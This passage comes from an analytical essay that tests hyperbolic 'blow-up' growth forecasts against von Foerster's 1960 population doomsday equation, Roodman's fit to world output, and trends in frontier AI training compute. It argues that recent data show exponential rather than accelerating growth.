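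The exponent has changed completely. If the world had about 3.2 billion people in 1963, growth of 2.28% added 73 million that year. In 2026 the addition is 69 million. Judged by those two years alone, the exponent since 1963 has been about zero: a much larger population gains roughly the same number of people a year. (The yearly additions were not constant in between, so this is only a comparison of endpoints.)

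### Whether the authors believed it

Javier Birchenall reviewed the forecast this autumn in *Science*, the journal that had published it, under the title *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) describes Birchenall's piece as recovering the paper's modelling innovation, early successes and ultimate failure, but objects that Birchenall takes the prediction too seriously. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, says the date was tongue-in-cheek. According to Rocha, von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to intervene, and wanted to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that adapts. He also wanted to persuade people to act before finite resources forced them to.

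The paper partly supports Rocha's account of its purpose. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had before, and proposing a peoplo-stat would have been pointless if von Foerster and his co-authors had thought the blow-up inevitable. But they could urge people to limit births without expecting any limits to take hold. They say that a control mechanism would be extraordinarily difficult to establish, and they express "considerable confidence" that technology will keep pace for at least three more generations. Rocha's account also rests partly on later conversations, and von Foerster may have seen the paper differently by then.

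MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's own papers and still can't say for certain whether the article was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never dropped his deadpan manner in public. *Science* once sent him a letter about the article that he took for an attack. He wrote a withering reply, then had to revise it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was a joke.

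The choice of a Friday the 13th that was also von Foerster's birthday was a provocation, but the forecast's three constants came from a least-squares fit with stated errors. The forecast can be judged on those constants and errors, whatever von Foerster and his coauthors privately believed.

### What the error band left out

The 5.5-year margin measured how far errors in the population estimates could move the date, assuming the same equation held until then. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" discussed the reliability of the extrapolation and gave two reasons to trust it, but neither tested that assumption.

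First, they calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date with the same equation and the population evidence of their own time. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. These errors were measured against the date from the 1960 fit, so their shrinking shows only that fits to more of the same data get closer to the fit to all of it, not that the forecast was becoming more accurate.

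"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also points out that its forecast extrapolates only 4% beyond the last observation, or about 70 years on top of nearly 2,000. But over those 70 years, the projected population rises from about 3 billion to infinity.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) refitted population from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that the hyperbola describes only the years from about 1700 to 2000. Before then, growth followed a slower curve. The number of people added per year roughly quadrupled at the switch, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If Yakovenko is right, the 1960 fit covered both periods without revealing the change. For the year 1, the slower curve gives about 190 million people, while the 1960 equation gives 95 million. An error that large at even one of the 24 points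 would have pushed the typical deviation above 7%, so the early estimates that von Foerster's group used were probably much lower than modern ones.

Hyperbolic fits also give dates that differ by far more than 5.5 years. Yakovenko reports three fits that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette made to data up to 2000, each with a blow-up year chosen in advance. *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the curve and suggests a date around 2100, which still looks reasonable by eye.

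| Fit | Blow-up date | Power of the time left (q) | Exponent (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 2026.87 | 0.99 | 2.01 |
| Johansen and Sornette | 2030 | 0.88 | 2.14 |
| Johansen and Sornette | 2040 | 1.01 | 1.99 |
| Johansen and Sornette | 2050 | 1.14 | 1.88 |
| Yakovenko | 2030 | 1 | 2 |
| *End of the world in 2026?* | about 2100 | 1.17 | 1.85 |

The dates span more than 70 years, while the exponent stays between 1.85 and 2.14. None of these values is anywhere near 1, so the forecast did not fail because someone mistook an exponential for a hyperbola. Over the period of the fit, growth really did accelerate in the way the equation requires. A well-measured exponent above one was simply not enough to carry the curve to its date. (Later writers nonetheless fitted the same equation to world output.)

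Yakovenko's replacement for the blow-up has a similar problem. Since population can't become infinite, Yakovenko borrowed a formula from quantum physics that follows the hyperbola at first, then bends into a symmetrical peak. This curve fits the data from 1700 to 2023 well, including the slowdown, and puts the peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. The UN figure for July 2026 is already above that. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, but even from the World Bank's 8.062 billion in 2023, growth of 0.83% a year would take the population past the predicted maximum around the end of 2025. *Growing or shrinking?* (Foxen, 2024) reports that the UN's demographers expect a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

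## World output since 10,000 BCE

World population stopped growing hyperbolically when people began having fewer children, but the economy can keep accelerating if each person produces more. Roodman fitted the growth equation to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His paper, dated June 2020 and posted as a preprint in May 2026, contains the most careful fit of this equation to economic history. The fit gives an exponent well above one and a median blow-up date of 2047.

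### The data and the model

The series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first figure is 4 million people times $400 a year each, which the economist Angus Maddison took as bare subsistence. The early population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Maddison estimated income per person for the years 1 and 1000, and from 1500 onwards. Roodman filled most of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population.

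The ancient output figures are therefore mostly population figures converted into dollars. The assumption is also sometimes wrong. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, but in this series world income per person falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400.

The model adds losses and random shocks to the growth equation:

dY = (s Y^p + δY) dt + σ √(Y · Y^p) dW

Y is output, and s Y^p is the power law, with s in place of k. The δ term is negative in the fit, so it represents a constant rate of loss, as when tools wear out and people forget skills. dW is a random shock at each instant, and σ sets its size. Because the shocks have lasting effects, one early invention or plague can move the takeoff by centuries. Without shocks, an economy that starts below a certain size shrinks towards zero, and one that starts above it grows to infinity in finite time.

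The shocks grow with the economy, even in percentage terms. Roodman chose this form because it gives exact formulas for the probability of each level of output at each date, and he warns that it may misjudge how random history was. It seems to overstate the randomness of recent growth. With his estimates, the shocks at the 2019 level of output have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points a year, but actual growth in his data stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% every year since 1950. Because the model allows for such large shocks, decades of disappointing growth need not worsen its fit much.

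### The exponent and the date

Roodman reports the exponent as B = p − 1 = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so p is 1.55. Ege Erdil later reused this exponent for AI. Starting from 2019 output, the model's median date for output becoming infinite is 2047. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a less technical account, gives that median a 95% confidence range of ±16 years.

In the model, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10^−69. By 2019 the economy was so far above the size below which losses exceed gains that almost no series of negative shocks could bring it back down. But this figure, like the 1960 error band, assumes that the equation is right.

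The fit looks good over the whole period. When Roodman simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE, actual output stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. A statistical test also decisively rejected exponential growth, but only in the form of a single growth rate for twelve thousand years, which few people believe in. Another test went against the model because its errors, which should be independent, come in runs, with output too high for several observations and then too low for several more.

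He also refitted the model to different data:

| Data | Exponent p | Median blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: from 10,000 BCE, mostly every ten years after 1950 | 1.55 | 2047 |
| Every year after 1950 | 1.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, mostly every ten years after 1950 | 1.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 1.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred, with uncertain early figures lowered | 1.49 | 2050 |
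| Preferred, with uncertain early figures raised | 1.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred, ending in 2000 | 1.60 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's output series, ending in 2000 | 1.52 | 2022 |
| Population instead of output | 1.56 | 2175 |

The exponent never comes close to one, but the date is much less stable. For output alone, it ranges from 2022, which has already passed, to 2073. Using every year after 1950 instead of every tenth year moves the date by 26 years, more than the stated margin of error. Roodman prefers the ten-year spacing, which is reasonable because yearly data include booms and recessions that soon reverse and could pull the exponent down.

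Adding the 19 years of data after 2000 moved the blow-up date from 2031 to 2047.

The estimated exponent also depends on the method. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reads De Long's data as showing growth rates roughly proportional to the size of the economy, which means an exponent near 2. Roodman gets 1.52 from his version of the same series.

### Why a larger economy might grow faster

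The usual explanation is that people can share ideas without using them up. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this into a short model. Inventing something costs the same however many people go on to use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, the growth rate of technology, A, is proportional to the number of people, N:

(dA/dt)/A = hN

Here h is research output per person. The second step comes from Thomas Malthus: for most of history, better technology produced more people instead of richer ones. Land is fixed, so each extra person adds less food than the last, and population can grow only as technology improves. If λ is land's share of output, population grows 1/λ times as fast as technology, which gives

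(dN/dt)/N = (h/λ) N

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, so the exponent is 2, as in the 1960 fit.

Ideas may get harder to find as technology advances. Kremer allows for this with a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones, dA/dt = hNA^φ, where a lower φ means that existing technology helps less with the next invention, or even hinders it. The population exponent then becomes 2 − λ(1 − φ). If φ is zero and land's share, λ, is a third, the exponent is 1.67, which is still well above one.

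The exponent can fall below one, though. Roodman cites research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the United States that implies a φ of about −2.1. With that value, whether output blows up depends on land's share. If the share is a third, the exponent is 0.97 and there is no blow-up. If it is a tenth, which Kremer uses when the model includes capital, the exponent is 1.69 and output blows up.

Kremer also found that, among societies that had no technological contact with each other, those that started with more people had faster growth in technology and population. This evidence doesn't rely on the shape of one curve. It supports the mechanism, though not any particular exponent.

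Roodman extends the idea to an economy with four inputs: labour, capital, skills and technology. Suppose the economy starts with one unit of each, produces one unit of output, and invests enough to add one unit to every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now four. The next round of investment adds four units to each input, which triples them and multiplies output by nine. The round after that multiplies it by 49.

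Economists' standard models don't behave this way because they fix the growth of some inputs from outside. In Robert Solow's 1950s model, technology and labour grow at constant rates however rich the economy becomes, which keeps everything else growing steadily. Roodman shows that once every input responds to output, steady growth is possible only if the feedbacks balance exactly, just as the one-variable equation produces steady growth only if p is exactly one. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2023) similarly criticises later growth theories for typically needing a "knife-edge" spillover that small-scale evidence doesn't confirm.

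American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at about the same pace. Population growth therefore does not seem to explain the steady growth in output per person.

This is a good argument against assuming an exponent of exactly one, but not against an exponent below one, which also needs no fine-tuning. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, which corresponds to an exponent of zero. The yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that professional forecasts fit this pattern better than exponential growth. Productivity is only one part of output, but it is the part supposed to drive the acceleration.

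### The slowdown since 1973

The table compares average growth in Roodman's data with the growth his preferred estimates imply, without shocks, over the same range of output.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth from the fitted equation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 1 to 1500 | 0.08% | 0.22% |
| 1500 to 1820 | 0.31% | 0.42% |
| 1820 to 1913 | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
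| 1950 to 1973 | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| 1973 to 2019 | 3.4% | 4.7% |

The growth rate of world output rose in every period until the last. Output in the last period was much larger than in the one before but grew more slowly, so the exponent estimated from those two periods alone is about 0.7. Slower population growth accounts for roughly a third of the drop in growth. Slower growth in output per person accounts for the rest, so falling birth rates alone do not explain the drop.

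The gap was even wider at the end of the data, in 2019, when the fitted equation gives growth of about 7% a year but the economy grew by 2.9%. Keeping the exponent at 1.55 but starting from the actual growth rate moves the date when output becomes infinite to about 2082, 35 years later than the published median. Roodman's fitted curve also has output reaching $500 trillion in 2037, which would require average growth of 11% a year from 2019.

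Roodman compared each observation with the predictions of a model fitted only to earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, and the four observations since 1990 were low relative to its predictions. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model implies.

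He doesn't think this is conclusive, because earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. The table has a possible example: growth was far below the fitted rate for the fifteen centuries before 1500, and then it accelerated. A slow half-century doesn't rule out another acceleration, but it makes 2047 hard to defend, because the published calculation starts from a growth rate that the economy didn't have.

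### Other curves for the same history

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fitted a sum of four exponentials to a similar series going back two million years. Output doubled every 230,000 years under hunting, every 860 years under farming, every 58 years in a mode between farming and industry, and every 15 years under industry. The average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

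That comparison favors the exponentials, because a sum of four has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three. Hanson also had no good interpretation of the 58-year mode, which seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry. However, the sum of exponentials passed a test that few of these curves have faced. Fitted only to data up to 1900, it predicted 35-fold growth in output over the following century, and the actual figure was 37-fold.

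This approach is appealing because an economy may need to reach a certain size or density before a faster way of growing becomes possible. Growth then stays steady until the next change. But the slowdown is a problem here too, because output has doubled about every 21 years since 1973, rather than every 15.

Models that replace the hyperbola can also predict a sharp acceleration. Hanson prefers a model with three growth modes and adjustable transitions between them. If the next transition resembles the earlier ones, output would start doubling every two weeks or so within the next century. This is a very loose guess, because it is based on only two or three past transitions. Roodman's reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* points out that the mode after that could arrive within days. Hanson finds an endless series of modes unreasonable and expects physical limits to end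 the series.

Ronald Lee's 1988 model has the same feedback between people and technology as Kremer's, but in Lee's, advanced technology eventually slows population growth, which could explain the fall in birth rates. Lee's model produces double exponentials, so it has no blow-up date. Roodman explains that its growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology instead of powers of them. Kremer kept much of Lee's reasoning but used powers, so his model again reaches infinity at a finite date.

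A one-variable version of Lee's equation would fit output poorly, because it requires each tenfold increase in output to raise the growth rate by the same number of percentage points, whereas the actual rise was tiny before 1500 and large afterwards. Lee's model has two variables, so it is more flexible. Still, neither model bases its choice of logarithms or powers on anything known about how people invent things.

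### How much the ancient data can support

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* (2020), Garfinkel doubts that anyone can detect hyperbolic growth in the ancient figures. The paper traces Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), from What We Owe the Future, reviews six population datasets and describes the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work".

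Garfinkel regressed population growth on population using only data up to 1700 and estimated an exponent between about 0.8 and 1.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 2 but includes exponential growth. He thinks the Industrial Revolution may have been a one-off change, after which growth settled at a higher rate. He also thinks that foragers, farmers and industrial societies grow for different reasons, and that one equation with fixed constants is unlikely to describe them all.

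Roodman replies that Garfinkel mostly argues against an exponent of 2, although any exponent above 1 leads to a singularity. That is a fair point, but the range for the exponent from the pre-1700 data extends below 1, so those data can't establish a singularity either.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended the accelerating curve in the comments on Garfinkel's essay. One of his arguments is that growth must have sped up well before industrialization. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have meant 13,000-fold growth, far more than anyone believes happened. Christiano concedes that this argument depends on the population estimate for the year 1. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same rate gives 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which is plausible, and the evidence for early acceleration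 mostly disappears.

Roodman's check on the ancient data doesn't cover an error in the year 1 figure alone, which would change the growth rates on either side of it in opposite directions. He raised or lowered all the uncertain figures together, by an amount that shrinks smoothly towards the present, and the exponent barely moved.

For the years after 1500, where the data are better, Christiano thinks continuous acceleration fits much better than a few exponentials. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look like acceleration while it was under way, and that crops brought from the Americas gave population an unusual boost at the start. Garfinkel seems right that these centuries can't distinguish the two accounts, since they show only that growth accelerated, which both sides accept. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* similarly calls accelerating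 growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit. Roodman himself finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are past.

### What Roodman takes the infinity to mean

Roodman also expects the equation to stop holding before its blow-up date, because it leaves out factors that matter more as growth speeds up. New ideas take time to spread, people change how much they invest when their circumstances change, and the energy reaching the economy is limited. Time lags alone would keep output from becoming infinite, but it could still become enormous, and he considers AI the most plausible cause if that happens.

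Roodman also tried adding natural resources that economic activity uses up and that recover slowly. Output took off as before, then collapsed almost to zero when the resources ran out. He hopes this is unrealistic, and people in the model cannot change course. He concludes that an economy whose growth feeds on itself is unstable and could surge, collapse, or both.

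## Compute used to train frontier AI models

The compute used to train the largest AI models has grown about four billionfold since 2010, compared with about 46,000-fold growth in world output over Roodman's twelve thousand years of data. This wider range makes the exponent much easier to measure. For the years since 2010, the exponent is almost exactly one, which implies no blow-up date. Fits that start in the 1950s give an exponent above one, and therefore a blow-up date, mainly because the growth rate jumped once, around 2010.

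### How researchers estimate training compute

Most recent studies use a public database from Epoch AI, which covers over 3,700 models from 1950 onwards, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Trend fits usually include only "notable" models, such as those that set a record on a benchmark, attracted many citations or had many users. Developers often don't publish a model's training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it.

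Researchers estimate training compute in two main ways, from the hardware or from the model's design. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* applies both to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second. If the cards ran at a third of that speed, training took 5.0 × 10^17 operations (FLOP). The other method counts the operations the design requires. AlexNet processed 1.2 million images 90 times, at 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Each step is two operations, and learning from an image takes about three times as much work as classifying it, so the total is just under 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The two estimates agree closely for AlexNet, though OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three.

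Neither method works well when a company discloses almost nothing, so Epoch AI may instead estimate compute from the model's benchmark scores. It fits curves of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the amount of compute that would produce the scores of the model in question. Better algorithms also raise scores, so an algorithmic improvement can inflate the estimate. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency.

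Epoch AI's *Estimation* divides the database's figures into three confidence levels. The 90% range extends a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is in the speculative group because its figure relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Epoch AI gives 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5 in one table and 6.4 × 10^25 in another, less than a third as much.

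Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports 70 notable base models from 2023, of which only 44 had a compute figure. Epoch's database also omits models that companies never announced, and it generally counts only the final training run. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) explains that papers often don't report the earlier runs that developers use to choose settings.

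These gaps matter most at the end of the series, because an estimated blow-up date is most sensitive to the latest data points. As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies were using a lot of their compute for experiments, to find better training methods before starting long and expensive runs. Grok 4 had also not proved markedly better than smaller models. A company's total compute can therefore keep growing while its largest training run does not.

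### Published growth rates since 2018

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, gives the current estimate that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Earlier studies found very different rates.

| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Well-known results | 1959–2012 | 1.4-fold | 2 years |
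| OpenAI | Well-known, compute-heavy results | 2012–2018 | 11.5-fold | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All milestone models | 1952–2009 | 1.5-fold | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.4-fold | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Unusually large models | 2015–2022 | 2.3-fold | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1-fold | 5.9 months |
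| Epoch AI | Ten largest to date | 2010–2024 | 5.3-fold | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest to date | 2018–2024 | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

Before about 2010, training compute roughly followed Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth sped up when deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, became popular. OpenAI dated the change to about 2012 and Sevilla's group to about 2010, though the group found that the choice of year barely affected its results.

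OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time attracted a lot of attention in 2018, but the trend did not last. Had it continued, training compute would have grown about 600-fold from AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program at the end of OpenAI's series, to GPT-3 in May 2020. An analysis by Alex Lyzhov, which Sevilla and colleagues cite, found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years.

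Sevilla and colleagues argue that both analyses mixed two separate trends. They say the compute used to train ordinary models kept doubling every five to six months, while a few very large models from rich companies started a slower-growing trend 100 to 1,000 times higher. An analysis covering only the years when the large models first appeared would show very fast growth, and one starting just afterwards would show almost none. This explains the disagreement well, but Sevilla's group chose the large models by eye, then set a statistical threshold to match, and says it is not confident in the distinction.

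Epoch AI's 2024 study had three times as many compute estimates and replaced this threshold with a simpler rule, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest at its release. Under this rule, growth in frontier compute slowed in about 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year, possibly because early deep-learning experiments used much less hardware than was available. Researchers could therefore scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, at around 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation.

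Language models gave another growth rate that was misleadingly high for forecasting, because it included a catch-up that ended in about 2020. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, almost twice as fast as that of frontier models as a whole. But language models had started well below the largest game-playing models, and once they caught up, growth in the ten largest slowed to fivefold a year.

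The 2024 study also tested the trend by extending it from GPT-3. Growth of fourfold to fivefold a year predicted 4 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023, and Epoch AI's estimate for that model is 5 × 10^25. Grok 4 provides a later test. Extending the same growth rates to July 2025 gives 3.7 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, a range that includes Grok 4's 5 × 10^26. By September 2026, however, even fourfold growth would have reached 1.9 × 10^27, almost four times the largest known run. Either the largest run has fallen behind the trend, or a company has trained a larger model without disclosing enough to estimate its compute.

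### The exponent in each window

A constant growth rate means an exponent of one, so most rows of the table above imply no date on their own. Only a change in the rate can imply one. Comparing groups of models is a better way to look for such a change than comparing single models, because the largest model of one year is sometimes smaller than the largest of the year before.

This calculation takes the five largest models in each two-year period from Epoch AI's table, which runs from 2010 to September 2025, and averages their release dates and the logarithms of their compute. Between successive groups, compute grew 5.5-fold, 10.9-fold, 5.0-fold, 3.1-fold, 4.5-fold, 5.2-fold and 4.2-fold per year. Regressing the logarithm of the relative growth rate on the logarithm of compute gives an exponent of 0.99, with a standard error of 0.01.

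The next table adds other windows. The regression in each of the first three rows uses only two growth rates, one from each side of the change around 2010, so its standard error can't be estimated.

| Window | Data | Exponent p | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–2017 | OpenAI's two rates | 1.13 | 2019 |
| 1952–2022 | Sevilla and colleagues, all models | 1.06 | 2028 |
| 1952–2025 | Record-setting models before 2010, five largest after | 1.05 | 2032 |
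| 2010–2022 | Sevilla and colleagues, before and after 2016 | 0.98 | none |
| 2010–2025 | Five largest in each two-year period | 0.99 ± 0.01 | none |
| 2020–2025 | Five largest in each year | 0.96 ± 0.11 | none |

Every fitting window that spans the change in growth rate gives a finite takeoff date, but none of the later windows does. The dates come from the false exponent that a power-law fit produces when the data are piecewise exponential. The growth rate roughly quadruples across the change, while compute rises by about ten orders of magnitude between the midpoints of the two periods. The regression spreads the jump in growth rate evenly over that range of compute and treats it as a continuous acceleration.

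The dates in the first three rows also get later. OpenAI added its data for 1959 to 2012 in November 2019. Fitting the power law to its two rates that month would have given a blow-up date of April 2019, seven months in the past. The fit to data up to 2022 gives 2028, and the fit to data up to 2025 gives 2032. The three fits use different sets of models, so not all of the movement comes from the extra years. As long as the actual growth rate stays constant, each new year of data makes the date later.

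The fitted line also overstates current growth. In the third row, it implies growth of about 17-fold a year in 2025, when the real figure is about fivefold. Starting from the real rate with the same exponent would move the date from 2032 to 2037.

An exponent of 1.05 would have been obvious in the data since 2010, because annual growth would have risen from 5.5-fold at the start to about 90-fold by 2025. The last figure in the series is 4.2-fold.

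The years since 2020 alone can't settle the question. Compute in the yearly groups grew about 2,000-fold, and the fitted exponent is 0.96 with a standard error of 0.11. That allows an exponent of 1.07, which would put the blow-up about nine years away. The estimate also depends on how three models are counted. Four of the five largest models of 2022 are PaLM, a Google language model, and three models that Google made by training PaLM further. Counting PaLM once and filling the group with the next-largest models raises the exponent to 1.09, with a standard error of 0.24, and produces a blow-up date of 2032.

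In a 2024 study, Epoch AI fitted a hyperbola directly and compared it with an exponential, using a score that penalises extra parameters. For all notable models since 2010, the hyperbola scored slightly worse, by 2.7 points, though it scored better in 24% of random resamplings of the data. For the ten largest models, it scored 37 points worse and was never better in the resamplings. Epoch AI concludes that it can't rule out an acceleration among notable models, and suggests that growth may have accelerated smoothly over a longer history.

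The 37-point gap probably overstates the evidence against the hyperbola. A hyperbola with a sufficiently distant blow-up date is almost identical to an exponential, so it should score worse by at most the penalty for its extra parameter. Yet Epoch AI's hyperbola fitted the ten largest models worse than the exponential even before the penalty. Perhaps the fit held part of the curve fixed, or the search for the best parameters stopped too early. The exponential's better fit still makes sense, because frontier growth slowed after 2018 and a hyperbola's growth rate can only rise.

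### The AlphaGo models

Two Go-playing programs that DeepMind introduced in 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, had a large effect on the early estimates. In its older figures, Epoch AI estimated that each used more than 10^23 FLOP in training, over ten times as much as any earlier model. They are unusual examples of machine learning because most of that compute went into simulating games to produce training data.

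An outlier at the end of a series makes growth seem to speed up. Once later models have extended the series, the same outlier makes growth seem to slow down. Setting both AlphaGo models at 10^23 in the two-year groups shows the reversal:

| Compute of the two AlphaGo models | Exponent, 2010–2017 | Exponent, 2010–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP each | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Epoch AI's newer, lower figures | 0.99 | 0.99 |

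With the older figures, a forecaster at the end of 2017 would have found hyperbolic growth and a blow-up in mid-2023. Eight years later, the same two AlphaGo models would have been evidence for an exponent below one. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that including the AlphaGo models lowered estimated growth since 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. Sevilla and colleagues also found that including them slowed the trend in record-setting models, and they caution against fitting trends to records because outliers are likely to dominate.

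Epoch AI's newer table largely removes the problem. It lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20, each less than a hundredth of the old figure. OpenAI had calculated that compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. With the newer figure, the increase is only about 1,400-fold, and the doubling time between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero rises from 3.4 months to 5.8.

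Still, OpenAI's fast trend was only partly an artefact of AlphaGo. Google's translation system of September 2016 used 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 14,000 times as much as AlexNet four years earlier, which is a doubling every 3.5 months. The 10.9-fold rate in the two-year groups also suggests that growth was unusually fast in the early years of deep learning. Growth then slowed, so this early period doesn't support an exponent above one.

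### Where the growth comes from

Training compute is each chip's maximum speed multiplied by the number of chips, the time they run and the fraction of maximum speed they achieve. Epoch AI estimated how fast the first three have grown in frontier models since 2018.

| Part | Growth per year | Range (10th to 90th percentile) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |
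| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |

The shares compare the logarithms of the growth rates because the rates multiply. The product of the three rates is 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth in compute over the same period, because Epoch AI lacks some of the figures for many models. Using only models with all three figures gives 4.3-fold. The fraction of full speed that the chips achieve has grown by perhaps 1.1-fold a year, but that estimate comes from only 22 models. The results are similar for the five or fifteen largest models, although the number of chips matters more among the five largest.

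Training time can't keep growing at this rate. A developer that starts a very long run commits itself to today's algorithms and chips, and a competitor that starts later with better ones can finish with a better model on the same day. If algorithms and chips together improve at a relative rate r, a run of length L that must end on a given date starts with methods and hardware that are worse by a factor of e^(−rL). What the run achieves is therefore proportional to

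L e^(−rL)

This is largest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, so r is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate. The confidence interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the pace of algorithmic progress is so uncertain.

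Faster algorithmic progress shortens the optimal training run. If AI sped up research so that algorithms improved sixfold a year, while chips kept improving at their current rate, the optimal length would fall to 5.7 months. The progress that many people expect to drive takeoff would therefore reduce run length, one of the three sources of growth in training compute.

Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that pace it would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Developers can add new chips during a run, which weakens the case for waiting until they can afford a larger cluster. But buying chips just before better ones arrive is still a disadvantage, so Epoch AI includes hardware progress in its calculation.

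If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, annual growth in compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. A regression across this slowdown would give a lower exponent. To avoid the slowdown, developers would have to use many more chips per run, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run across several sites. On the figures since 2018, growth in the number of chips per run would have to rise from 1.69-fold to about 2.6-fold a year, doubling every 9 months instead of every 16, and compute would still grow only exponentially.

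If compute grew hyperbolically with an exponent of 1.1, starting from today's fivefold annual growth, it would be growing 25-fold a year after 3.1 years. If training time were fixed and chips still became 1.41 times as fast each year, the number of chips in the largest run would then have to grow almost 18-fold a year, and that rate would have to keep rising.

Epoch AI's 2025 projections show growth in training compute slowing. In the median scenario, compute keeps growing 4.6-fold a year until 2030, after which shortages of power and chips slow investment. Investment also slows after 2030 in the aggressive scenario, which assumes investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon.

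## AI chips, capital spending and company revenue

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model is rising 3.5-fold a year. This roughly matches compute growing fivefold a year while chip performance per dollar improves by 50% a year. Growth at that steady rate does not imply a finite blow-up date. But growth rates have changed since 2022 for chip sales, capital spending by the big technology companies, and revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A forecaster can derive a blow-up date from any of these series if its growth rate rose.

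### Chip sales and the installed stock

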